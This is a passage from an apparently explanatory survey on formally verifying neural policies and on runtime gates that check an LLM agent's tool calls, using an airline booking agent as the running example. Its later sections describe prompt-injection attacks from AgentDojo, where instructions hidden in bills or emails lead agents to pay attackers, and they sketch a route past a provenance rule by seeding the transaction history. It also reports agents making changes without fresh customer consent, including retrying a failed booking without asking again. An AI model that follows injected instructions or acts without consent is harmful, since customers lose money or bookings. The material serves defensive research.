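G evaluates a reply without the question, so it can accept a reply to an out-of-domain question if the wording fits the domain. In Emde and colleagues' example of a tax-advice chatbot, "Once a year" is a good answer to how often a tax report is due but a terrible one to how often a person should shower, and G(y) is the same in both cases. They suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its replies, so that G could reject the reply about showering.

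A small guide model may also fail to distinguish sentences with similar words and opposite meanings. "Your booking is cancelled" and "your booking is not cancelled" are both ordinary sentences for an airline, and G would probably assign them similar probabilities. Emde and colleagues accept that VALID probably can't align a model in this sense, and can only stop it from producing text on other subjects.

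That would still help the airline by making it harder to use the booking agent as a free programming assistant, or to get it to write something offensive under the airline's name. But the basic-economy and confirmation properties concern tool calls that are normal in this domain, so a guide trained on booking records would give a cancellation call a high probability whether or not the customer had agreed to it.

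## Proving properties of a neural policy over a bounded operating domain

Researchers can often prove directly that a neural network chooses well when it bases its action on only a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. Such a proof covers the choice of action, which a filter on a model's text does not check. The verifier picks a region of inputs that represents the operating domain and proves that the output is acceptable at every point in it. A smaller region usually makes the proof easier.

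### How a smaller region helps

Most of these proofs concern networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and returns z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A tiny network with one input and two ReLUs is

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

The function returns 0 when x is negative, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is greater than 1. Its true range over the region −10 ≤ x ≤ 10 is therefore [0, 1].

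The simplest way for a program to bound the output is interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest value through each operation:

- ReLU(x) lies in [0, 10].
- x − 1 lies in [−11, 9], so ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 9].
- The difference lies in [0 − 9, 10 − 0] = [−9, 10].

This bound is correct but 19 times too wide. The output could reach −9 only if x were at most 0 in the first unit and 10 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it ignores the fact that both units receive the same x. A verifier using this method could not confirm that f(x) is always below 2, even though this is true.

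Now suppose that the operating domain guarantees 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5. The first unit's output lies in [0, 0.5]. The second unit's input lies in [−1, −0.5], so this unit is always off and returns 0. The computed range is [0, 0.5], which is exact. The verifier can delete the second unit on this domain, much as a partial evaluator deletes a test whose result is already known.

Better methods keep track of x by bounding each undecided unit between two straight lines. Over [−10, 10], ReLU(x) is at most x/2 + 5, and ReLU(x − 1) is at least (x − 1)/2. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels x and gives f(x) ≤ 5.5. A similar pair of lines gives f(x) ≥ −4.5. The range [−4.5, 5.5] is about half as wide as the one from interval arithmetic.

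### Splitting on undecided units

The verifier can recover the rest of the precision by considering the two states of an undecided unit separately. If x ≤ 1, the second unit is off, so f(x) = ReLU(x), and interval arithmetic gives [0, 1]. If x ≥ 1, both units are on and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. Interval arithmetic would still give [−8, 10] here, because it again bounds the two units independently. But the function is now linear, so linear programming, a standard method for linear constraints, finds its exact range. Together, the two cases give the true range, [0, 1].

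Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with n undecided units may need 2ⁿ of them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. One way to see why is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 1 if "a or b or not c" holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network can add up one such expression for every condition in the puzzle, with further units to rule out fractional inputs. Its output reaches the number of conditions exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below that number could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a method that does this. For large networks, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026)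 explains, verifiers usually settle for bounds that are always correct but may leave a true property unproved.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested their program, also called Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. The system's developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of over 2 gigabytes. Because that size was a concern for aircraft hardware, they explored replacing the table with neural networks totalling under 3 megabytes. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers chose a set of values for each of the last two and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. This is a kind of specialisation, although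 they trained each network directly instead of deriving it from a general one.

Each network takes the remaining five inputs and has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It scores five options: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It recommends the option with the lowest score. Each ReLU can be on or off, so checking every combination would mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex avoids checking nearly all the combinations of on and off ReLUs. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU constraint. It then repairs one broken constraint at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only after repairing that unit five times. Each split also tightens the bounds on other units. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units was enough to determine whether each of the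 others was on or off.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If it is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Both proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
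| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time | Not given |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11.1 hours |

Every property in the table begins with a condition on the inputs, which defines the region the verifier checks. The proofs' one weakness is that Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. It monitored the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

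### What verifiers can do in 2026

Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest in which each tool must prove a property or produce a counterexample within a time limit. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 cases, including the five on which Reluplex ran out of time. Three tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

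The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It searches for the best slopes for its lines, whereas the example above used a slope of one half. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (94%). Its results on seven of the benchmarks show what kinds of network it can handle.

| Network | Parameters | Varying inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
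|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Aircraft taxiing from camera images | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

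A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, but α,β-CROWN proved all of its benchmark properties. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, so most of the ReLUs probably stay active or stay inactive throughout the input region. A transformer also multiplies varying quantities together and applies exponentials, and linear bounds are looser for these operations than for a ReLU.

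The transformers in the table have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The property to be proved is that a transformer gives an image the same label when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of the full brightness range. The designers had removed the images that were easy to verify, so proofs would succeed on ordinary images more often than 123 times out of 200. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) verified many cases that earlier methods could not. They used tighter bounds, whose advantage grew with the depth of the network.

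Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. That result is hard to trust because the benchmark's designers had also removed images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. On other benchmarks, the organisers penalised ACT ten times for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such penalties, and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

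The verifier is therefore part of the trusted base. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to output a proof, which a simpler program could then check. They also point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its results. When an output is very close to the limit, rounding can determine whether the property holds.

### Proofs about a policy and its environment

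A proof that a label stays the same covers a single output, but an agent acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it observes next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that a policy that resists small disturbances at every step can still fail in the long run because its errors accumulate. A proof about a whole run therefore needs a model of the environment as well as the policy.

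The safety certificates in the table show how this works. A certificate is a small network that marks some states of the system as safe. The verifier has to prove two claims:

1. Every marked state satisfies the safety constraint.
2. From every marked state, the policy's action leads to another marked state.

If both are true, a run that starts in a marked state remains safe however long it lasts. The same reasoning applied to the invariant x ≥ y in the earlier loop program. The benchmark combines the certificate, the policy and the equations of motion into one network, so an ordinary verifier can check them together. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six.

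These proofs depend on an accurate model of the environment. For the quadrotor, the benchmark's designers trained a small network to approximate the true equations and used it in their place. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 cases, but its proofs apply to the approximation. If the real aircraft responds differently, for instance in a strong wind, it may leave the region proved safe. An airline would have a harder problem, because it could model its booking database exactly but has no equations that describe how its customers behave.

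### Turning a policy into a decision tree

Another approach is to replace the network with something simpler before trying to prove anything. A decision tree is a good candidate. It compares one input at a time with a threshold until it reaches an action, so a solver can easily work out which inputs lead where. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, presented a method called VIPER that trains a tree to imitate a network in one particular environment:

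1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states it visits. The first round uses the network, and later rounds use the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would take, and add it to the data.
3. Draw a training sample that favours states in which a wrong action is costly.
4. Train a new tree on this sample and return to step 1.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. Running the tree in step 1 exposes it to situations its own mistakes create, which the network might never have encountered. The weight in step 3 is the network's estimate of the total reward from a state, minus its estimate if the worst available action is taken first. In the video game Pong, the choice of action hardly matters while the ball is far away, but a wrong move can lose a point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. A state with weight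 1 is sampled 100 times as often as a state with weight 0.01. With this weighting, a tree of 769 nodes played Pong perfectly, whereas the same procedure without it needed 7,967 nodes.

Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the Pong tree always wins because they had no exact model of the game. They built a simpler version in which a ball bounces off three walls and the player's paddle guards the fourth side. The tree for this version had 31 nodes and achieved a perfect score in 50 test games. But a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and missed the ball. After either of two repairs, adding one test at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer, the solver proved in under five seconds that the player never loses.

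They also extracted a three-node tree that balances a pole on a moving cart. The proof covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

The trees in these simple tasks matched the networks' perfect scores. In a harder task, making a simulated two-legged robot run, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned a reward of 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189. Bastani and colleagues did not report a proof for that tree. As with a pruned or distilled network, a proof about a tree is useful only if the operator deploys the tree itself.

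*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies the idea to several agents that communicate. It trains one tree per agent on 100,000 examples of the network's actions, each described by 50 features. A tree limited to 15 successive tests has about 1,800 decision points, and one limited to 20 has about 4,200. The paper measures a tree's faithfulness by the share of 20,000 new examples on which the tree chooses the same action as the network. Both this measure and the training objective count all disagreements equally, so a tree can score well and still choose the wrong action in the few states where a mistake is disastrous, which VIPER's weighting was meant to prevent.

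A solver can easily handle trees of this size, but they are hard for a person to read. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, simplify extracted trees one edit at a time. They rerun the policy after each edit and keep the change only if a statistical test indicates that performance has not become meaningfully worse. The test only measures performance, so a safety proof for the original tree would have to be repeated for the simplified one.

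### Camera images and sentences

ACAS Xu receives distances and angles, so its operating domain is easy to write as ranges of numbers. This is harder for a policy that receives camera images. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety requirements concern objects and their positions, not pixels. No simple set of ranges for pixel values contains every picture of a runway and nothing else.

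The taxiing benchmark avoids this problem by putting an image generator in front of the controller. The generator turns four numbers into an image: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers representing variation in the surroundings. The verifier only has to consider ranges of those four numbers, which explains why a network of 203,000 parameters was easy to check. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so if it never produces images with rain on the lens, the proof does not apply when the camera is wet.

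Language presents a similar difficulty. One sentence classifier in the competition recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and another recognises medical questions. The designers rewrote each sentence in several ways and used a language model to convert every version into a point described by 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box containing those points, and the verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

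An airline could use this method for the part of its agent that decides whether a customer has agreed to a cancellation. The dangerous mistake is to read a refusal as consent, so the airline would draw boxes around refusals and prove that the classifier answers "no" throughout each one. The proof would not cover the model that turns sentences into numbers, and a customer might phrase a refusal in a way that falls outside every box. A refuted property, in turn, may not mean that the classifier would misread a real sentence. α,β-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 sentence properties by finding a misclassified point in the box, but some of those points may not correspond to any sentence.

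Properties are easier to prove when the possible inputs form a short list. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) isolates the part of a transformer that performs one task, restricts it to a finite set of inputs and a few candidate output tokens, and uses a solver to check what that part does. This method could suit typed fields such as the cabin class.

### The gap to large language models

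Researchers have begun to apply these methods to older language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next token after very small changes to its numerical representation of a text. At one size of change, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. It multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor of 2, chosen because tests with that value produced no false certificates. A factor of 1.5 would have certified 54%. Because the factor was chosen from tests, the result is strong evidence but not a proof. It also covers only one token, whereas the airline's agent produces hundreds in a conversation.

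Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the models that Cao tested on the airline tasks, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition.

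## Restricting tools and checking every call

Proving properties of a trillion-parameter model is infeasible, but an airline doesn't need such a proof if a smaller component decides which of the model's tool calls take effect. A runtime monitor watches a running system and reports or acts when a property is about to be broken. A gate is a runtime monitor that sits between an agent and its tools and allows or blocks each call before it takes effect. The model can then propose any call, and the verifier only has to check the gate, which can be a few dozen lines of ordinary code.

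### A proof about the gate

To guarantee the basic-economy property, a gate can treat every proposed flight change as follows:

1. Look up the booking in the database.
2. If the cabin class is basic economy and the new flights differ from the old ones, return an error to the agent.
3. Otherwise, pass the call to the tool.

Step 2 blocks the one forbidden combination of cabin class and flight change, whatever the customer writes. The proof also holds if the model is replaced.

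The proof assumes three things about the surrounding software. Every flight change must pass through the gate, and the lookup must return the true cabin class. That class must also stay the same until the change takes effect, so the database should carry out the lookup and the change as a single transaction. The trusted base therefore includes the gate, the lookup and the database, but not the model.

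### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor can use only the history of the current run so far. It can enforce a property if every violation shows in a finite history, because there is then a first call that breaks the property irreversibly, and the monitor can block that call. Computer scientists call these safety properties. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties. Both of the airline's properties are safety properties.

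No finite history can violate the rule "the agent eventually does what the customer asked", because the agent may still finish, however long it has delayed. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, encounter this problem in a rule language for agents. Their software adds each proposed call to the history and checks the result before the call runs, but it has to wait until the run is over to check rules about what must eventually happen. If such a rule has a deadline, the agent violates it by missing the deadline. A gate still could not prevent that violation, since blocking calls does not make an agent do its work.

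Many rules about information are also out of reach. Suppose the airline wants its replies to one customer to reveal nothing about another customer's booking. As Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, explain, confidentiality is a comparison between two runs. Take two situations that differ only in the secret, which is s₀ in one and s₁ in the other. The system keeps the secret if, for every such pair,

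distance(outputs given s₀, outputs given s₁) ≤ δ,

where the distance compares the probabilities of all possible outputs and δ is a small tolerance. If the agent answers "yes" to a customer, that word may be a stock reply or may depend on whether a certain person is on the flight. The difference lies in what the agent would have written had the secret been otherwise, which the monitor never sees. The airline can enforce a cruder rule instead, such as blocking every reply once the agent has opened another customer's record. This rule shows its violations in a finite history, but it also blocks harmless replies.

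### An automaton for consent

The confirmation property needs a gate with memory. For cancellations, two states per booking are enough:

- **No consent:** this is the starting state, in which the gate blocks cancellation. If the agent lists the details of the cancellation and the customer agrees, the automaton moves to "consent".
- **Consent:** the gate allows one cancellation and moves the automaton back to "no consent".

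The automaton for checking workflow graphs had a third state for violations. A gate doesn't need one because it blocks the call that would lead there. A cancellation can run only in "consent", only an agreement leads into that state, and each agreement permits one cancellation, which proves that no cancellation runs without its own agreement. Every booking has its own automaton, so agreeing to an extra suitcase on one trip doesn't permit the agent to cancel another. A careful designer would also withdraw consent if the customer changes their mind.

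As with the compiled booking agent, the proof does not cover the judgement of whether the customer has agreed, which a language model may get wrong.

The designer must also decide whether a failed call uses up the consent. In *NOMOS*, which compiles written policies into gates, a failed call does use it up. In one test conversation, a customer confirmed a new booking, the call failed because of badly formatted data, and the agent tried again without asking. The gate blocked the second attempt, and the agent handed the customer to a human. Blocking retries is inconvenient, but a retried call may differ from the one the customer approved.

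Agents also need a chance to recover after a call is blocked. Elkoussy and Perez tested two responses to violations on seven models. Blocking the call with a warning improved compliance for five models, while ending the run after three violations of the same rule gave the worst results for four. However, blocking with a warning doesn't enforce the rule, because an identical call goes through if the agent repeats it. A gate that supports a proof has to block the call every time.

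### Looking more than one call ahead

Some harm becomes unavoidable before any call looks wrong. Suppose a customer wants to move from a flight with a waiting list to a flight with one seat left. The airline requires that the customer must not end up without a seat. Cancelling the old booking first does not break this rule, because the new seat is still free. But someone on the waiting list gets the old seat at once, and somebody else may buy the new one before the agent books it.

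Shield synthesis, which Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats such a situation as a game between the agent, which chooses the calls, and its environment, which determines everything else. The designer marks the bad states, here "no seat held and none left". An algorithm then marks every state from which the environment can force a move into a marked state whatever the agent does, and repeats this step until it finds no more. In the example, it marks "no seat held and one left". In all the unmarked states, the customer holds a seat, which nobody else can take. The shield blocks any call that could lead to a marked state, so the agent must book the new seat before giving up the old one. The algorithm needs an exact model of the game, with few enough states to search.

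The older Simplex architecture, from control engineering, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simpler verified one, and switches to the verified one when a safety condition is at risk of being violated. For an airline's agent, the verified fallback could be a transfer to a human, which changes no booking.

Simplex protects only the conditions that its monitor checks. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave simulated cars commands that were safe as driving but wrong for the mission, such as skipping a required checkpoint. A Simplex monitor for driving safety detected none of these faults, and the cars completed 44% of their missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that predicted several steps ahead and also checked the mission's rules raised this to 73%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Simplex monitor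 had no information about the mission. An airline that checked only the format of its agent's calls would similarly miss calls that were correctly formatted but wrong.

### From a written policy to rules

Somebody has to turn the written policy into conditions that a gate can evaluate. The compiler in *NOMOS* does this in four passes:

1. **Parse:** ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. **Extract:** a language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing conditions from a fixed vocabulary. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
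3. **Resolve:** ordinary code compares each proposed rule with the tools' schemas, repairs or rejects defective ones, and keeps those that a majority of the five samples support.
4. **Materialise:** ordinary code writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

A rule is either a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition is true, or a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition is true. If a fact is missing, a prohibition lets the call through and a precondition blocks it, so a precondition is safer for requiring confirmation. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so it ignores any claim by the model that the customer has approved something.

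Many of the proposed rules could not have worked. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. In the airline domain, the model's rules required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only look things up or calculate. Other rules depended on arguments that their tools do not take.

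| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rules, five samples | 79 | 53 |
| Rejected as defective | 24 | 2 |
| Rejected in the vote | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |

The compiler also repaired five rules in each domain. Most of the fall from 79 to 10 comes from merging, since five readings of one policy largely repeat each other. The checks were still needed, because when the developers switched them all off on a separate set of proposals, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. Using a more capable model did not remove the problem, as one of its rules required authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could run, although the airline has no authentication tool. The checks look at one rule at a time, so they would pass two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

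### Replaying old conversations

A rule can work as code and still be wrong. In a test with a telecom company's policy, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the agent should send one.

To find such mistakes, *NOMOS* replays the rules over conversations recorded without the gate and counts how many calls each rule would have blocked in conversations that ended successfully. The telecom rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests, which is above the 90% threshold for raising an alarm. No airline or retail rule reached the threshold, though the airline's rules would have blocked 5 of 6 new bookings and 31 of 43 flight changes. Most of these blocks would have been justified, because the agent had relied on one "yes" to make a second change.

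A threshold that high finds only rules that are almost always wrong, and it missed a mistake in the basic-economy rule. The flight-change tool also changes the cabin, which the written policy permits for basic economy. The compiled rule checks only the cabin class, so it blocks every call to the tool for a basic-economy booking. All 15 calls it would have blocked in successful conversations changed only the cabin, and the policy permitted at least four of them. The rule guarantees the basic-economy property, but it also prevents customers from paying for an upgrade because it omits one of the two facts the property depends on.

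### Violations with and without the gate

The developers then ran an agent based on Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google, through *τ²-Bench*. They ran 250 airline and 456 retail conversations without the gate, and the same number of each with it.

| | State-changing calls | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 | 66.3% |
| Airline, gate | 116 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 | 30.8% |
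| Retail, gate | 582 | 40 | 6.9% |

*NOMOS* counts violations with separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop, because judging the gate by its own rules would be circular. The hand-written rules require a new "yes" for each change. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the gate are lower, at 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop. The gate reduces these to 2.6% and 5.3%. The hand-written rules do not check whether the agent listed the details before asking, so the figures cover only part of the confirmation property.

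The airline agent made only a third as many state-changing calls with the gate, but almost the whole fall consisted of calls it should not have made. Permitted calls fell only from 119 to 113. The gate refused 226 attempts, 61% of them for lack of confirmation and 23% because the booking was not eligible for cancellation. In retail, permitted calls rose from 423 to 542, probably because the agent asked for confirmation after a refusal and then tried again.

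Success on the airline tasks also rose, from 39.2% to 47.6% on single attempts, though a difference of this size could be random variation. The benefit is clearer over repeated attempts, where the rate of succeeding all three times rose from 23% to 37%. Blocking a forbidden cancellation keeps the database from ending up in the wrong state, which the benchmark counts as a failure, and gives the agent a chance to find the right answer. Retail success fell slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could also be random variation.

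Results with a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, need more caution. Its state-changing calls on the airline tasks fell from 413 to 28, while its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8% (117 of 250 conversations). At most 28 conversations can have contained a state-changing call, so at least 89 of the successes involved no change to the database. The benchmark evidently includes many requests that an agent ought to refuse. The gate makes a careless agent refuse them, but the result is weak evidence of how well that agent serves customers who are entitled to a change.

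Most of the remaining violations come from missing rules. All three airline violations concern baggage charges, and 21 of the 40 retail violations fall under two clauses that the compiler never turned into rules. The gate does not flag clauses that have no rule.

Hand-written rules need the same scrutiny. The four gates that Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote for the airline in *Reason Less, Verify More* raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gate for cancellation eligibility accounted for nearly all the improvement and was right all 161 times it blocked a call, while another gate was right only 5% of the time. On retail tasks the gates added little, because the tools there already reject many forbidden calls. The same four gates raised the success rate of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once.

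If a gate crashes, their software lets the call through, so that a bug in a gate doesn't stop legitimate work. To prove that a property always holds, the software would have to block the call instead.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

The violations so far were the agent's own mistakes, but an attacker can also cause them through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a bill. *AgentDojo* (2024) tests agents against this in simulated banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. Each test pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The benchmark also records how many user tasks the agent completes with and without attacks.

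*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each call against a list of permitted tools and arguments. A language model writes the first list from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from an attacker, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver determines whether the new list permits any call that the old one did not. If so, somebody has to approve the change; otherwise it takes effect at once. An attacker who deceives the model therefore cannot expand the agent's permissions, as long as the approver is careful. In the paper's AgentDojo tests, 6% of changes needed approval, and the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

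*NOMOS* compares the two approaches on the banking tasks, using Gemma both as the agent and to write Progent's lists. AgentDojo has no written policy for its bank, so *NOMOS* supplies a one-page policy. Its main rule is that money may go only to recipients named by the user or found in the account's transaction history. The policy was revised once in light of the agent's results without attacks, which may make the paper's own gate look better in the last column. The table covers 288 attacks and 48 runs without an attack.

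| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Tool filter | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS gate | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent were in two tasks where the agent has to pay a bill. The user's request did not name the account to pay, so the list could not restrict the recipient and allowed the attacker's account number. The NOMOS rule blocked the attacker's account in both tasks. In one of them it also blocked the real payment, because the genuine account number appeared only in the bill. A rule that checks only where a number came from cannot distinguish the two accounts.

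The zero in the table means that no attacker reached the benchmark's goal. In 8 of the 288 cases the agent still followed the injected instruction and paid someone already in the transaction history, which the rule allows. With Llama this happened in 11 of 140 cases. A real attacker could exploit the rule by first sending the victim a small payment, which might put the attacker's account into the history. AgentDojo's attacks cannot add transactions, so they do not test this.

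How much the gate interferes with legitimate work depends on the job. In banking it reduced completed tasks by 8.3 percentage points, though with only 16 different tasks this could be chance. On the Slack tasks, completion fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. People there routinely ask an assistant to find an article and send it to a channel, so the agent has to act on names and links it found by reading, as it does in an attack. Airline work is more like banking, since customers usually say which booking they mean.

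Progent's effect on task completion also varies. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that on a different benchmark, AgentDyn, two models completed 46.7% and 36.7% of tasks without any defence or attack, and both fell below 7% with Progent.

Measured attack success rates can also be too high, because AgentDojo scores some attacks by the calls the agent attempted, even if those calls were blocked. On the Slack tasks with Llama, the benchmark recorded a success rate of 10.5% against the NOMOS gate, although the gate blocked every harmful call in all eleven cases. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* therefore also reports a second rate, which counts an attack as a failure if the monitor denied every identifiable call that served the attacker's goal.

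### Withholding tools

An operator can also remove a tool that the agent does not need. This requires no rule or monitor, and the proof consists of reading the configuration and checking that no other tool has the same effect.

The measurements come from AgentDojo's tool filter, which has a model select the relevant tools for each task before the agent starts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tested the filter on 76 tasks and found that 6.5% of attacks still succeeded. Without an attack, the agent completed 69.7% of tasks, compared with 67.1% when it had all its tools, so withholding tools did not measurably reduce task completion. The banking results above are much worse, with 11.8% of attacks succeeding and task completion falling by 20.8 points. This is probably because the bank's users and attackers mostly need the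 same payment tools, so the filter can't block the attack without also making the task impossible. The two tests also used different agents, which may explain part of the gap.

An airline can choose the agent's tools once, by hand, instead of asking a model every time. Of the fourteen tools, six change data. An agent that only changes and cancels bookings doesn't need the tools for making new bookings and issuing compensation certificates, and without them it can't do either, whatever a customer writes. Removing them also closes a loophole in the written policy, at least within one conversation, because the agent can no longer cancel a basic-economy booking and make a new one in its place. The agent still needs the cancellation tool, so the gate that checks calls to it has to stay.

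### AgentCap and PACE

Two other systems from 2026 trace where the arguments of a call came from, but they make different assumptions. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires a separate permission for each call. A policy engine checks seven conditions, including that the agent has completed any required earlier steps and that protected arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, have support in a trusted source like the user's request. If all seven hold, the engine signs a token, which a second component verifies before passing the call on. In the paper's banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The model must also declare a purpose for each call, but *AGENTCAP* does not treat that declaration as evidence of good intent.

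Li and colleagues record the origin of each value in a graph. Before a risky call, their system PACE looks for paths that lead from untrusted or secret data to the call's effect, and chooses the least disruptive way to cut them, which is often to block the call. A separate check compares the call's effects with what the user's authenticated request permits. Li and colleagues prove that carrying out the cut stops any harmful chain recorded in the graph from completing. The proof requires each tool to declare all its inputs, outputs and effects. It also excludes text whose origin can't be traced after the model rewords it, which is a serious gap because agents constantly summarise and reword what they read.

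The proof also applies to a stricter system than the one in the experiments. The tested version may restore a blocked call if the check on its effects approves, which makes the system much more useful. In a smaller comparison using Qwen-3.8-27B, tracing paths alone reduced completed AgentDojo tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%, and adding the check on effects brought them back to 65.2%. Li and colleagues attribute the recovery on AgentDyn to the restored calls. However, restoring a call can reopen the path that the cut had closed. With the check on effects alone, no AgentDojo attack succeeded in that comparison and the agent completed 64.6% of tasks, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the graph adds security there.

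| | AgentCap | PACE |
|---|---|---|
| Source of permission | Policy written by hand for each application | User's authenticated request, with schemas and policies for each benchmark |
| What must be correct | Policy, labels on trusted and untrusted fields, signing keys, gateway | Translation of the request, declared effects, recorded origins |
| What follows | Every executed call satisfies the policy | In the strict version, recorded harmful chains cannot complete |
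| Attack measure on AgentDojo | Average over 949 attacks, one run | Worst group of attacks for each model |
| Attack success rate | 45.6% to 5.1% (GPT-4o); 33.2% to 0% (GPT-5.4) | 48% to 0% (Qwen-3.8-27B); 99.8% to 5.1% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash); 100% to 8.1% (gpt-5.6-luna) |
| Loss of completed tasks | 3.1 and 7.2 points | At most 2.9 points |

Both papers report a remaining rate of 5.1%, but the match is a coincidence, because one figure is an average and the other describes the most effective group of attacks. Li and colleagues also searched for new attacks on 30 targets that the user's request did not authorise. They succeeded on 21 without a defence and on none with PACE. With only 30 targets, the true rate with PACE could still be as high as about 11%.

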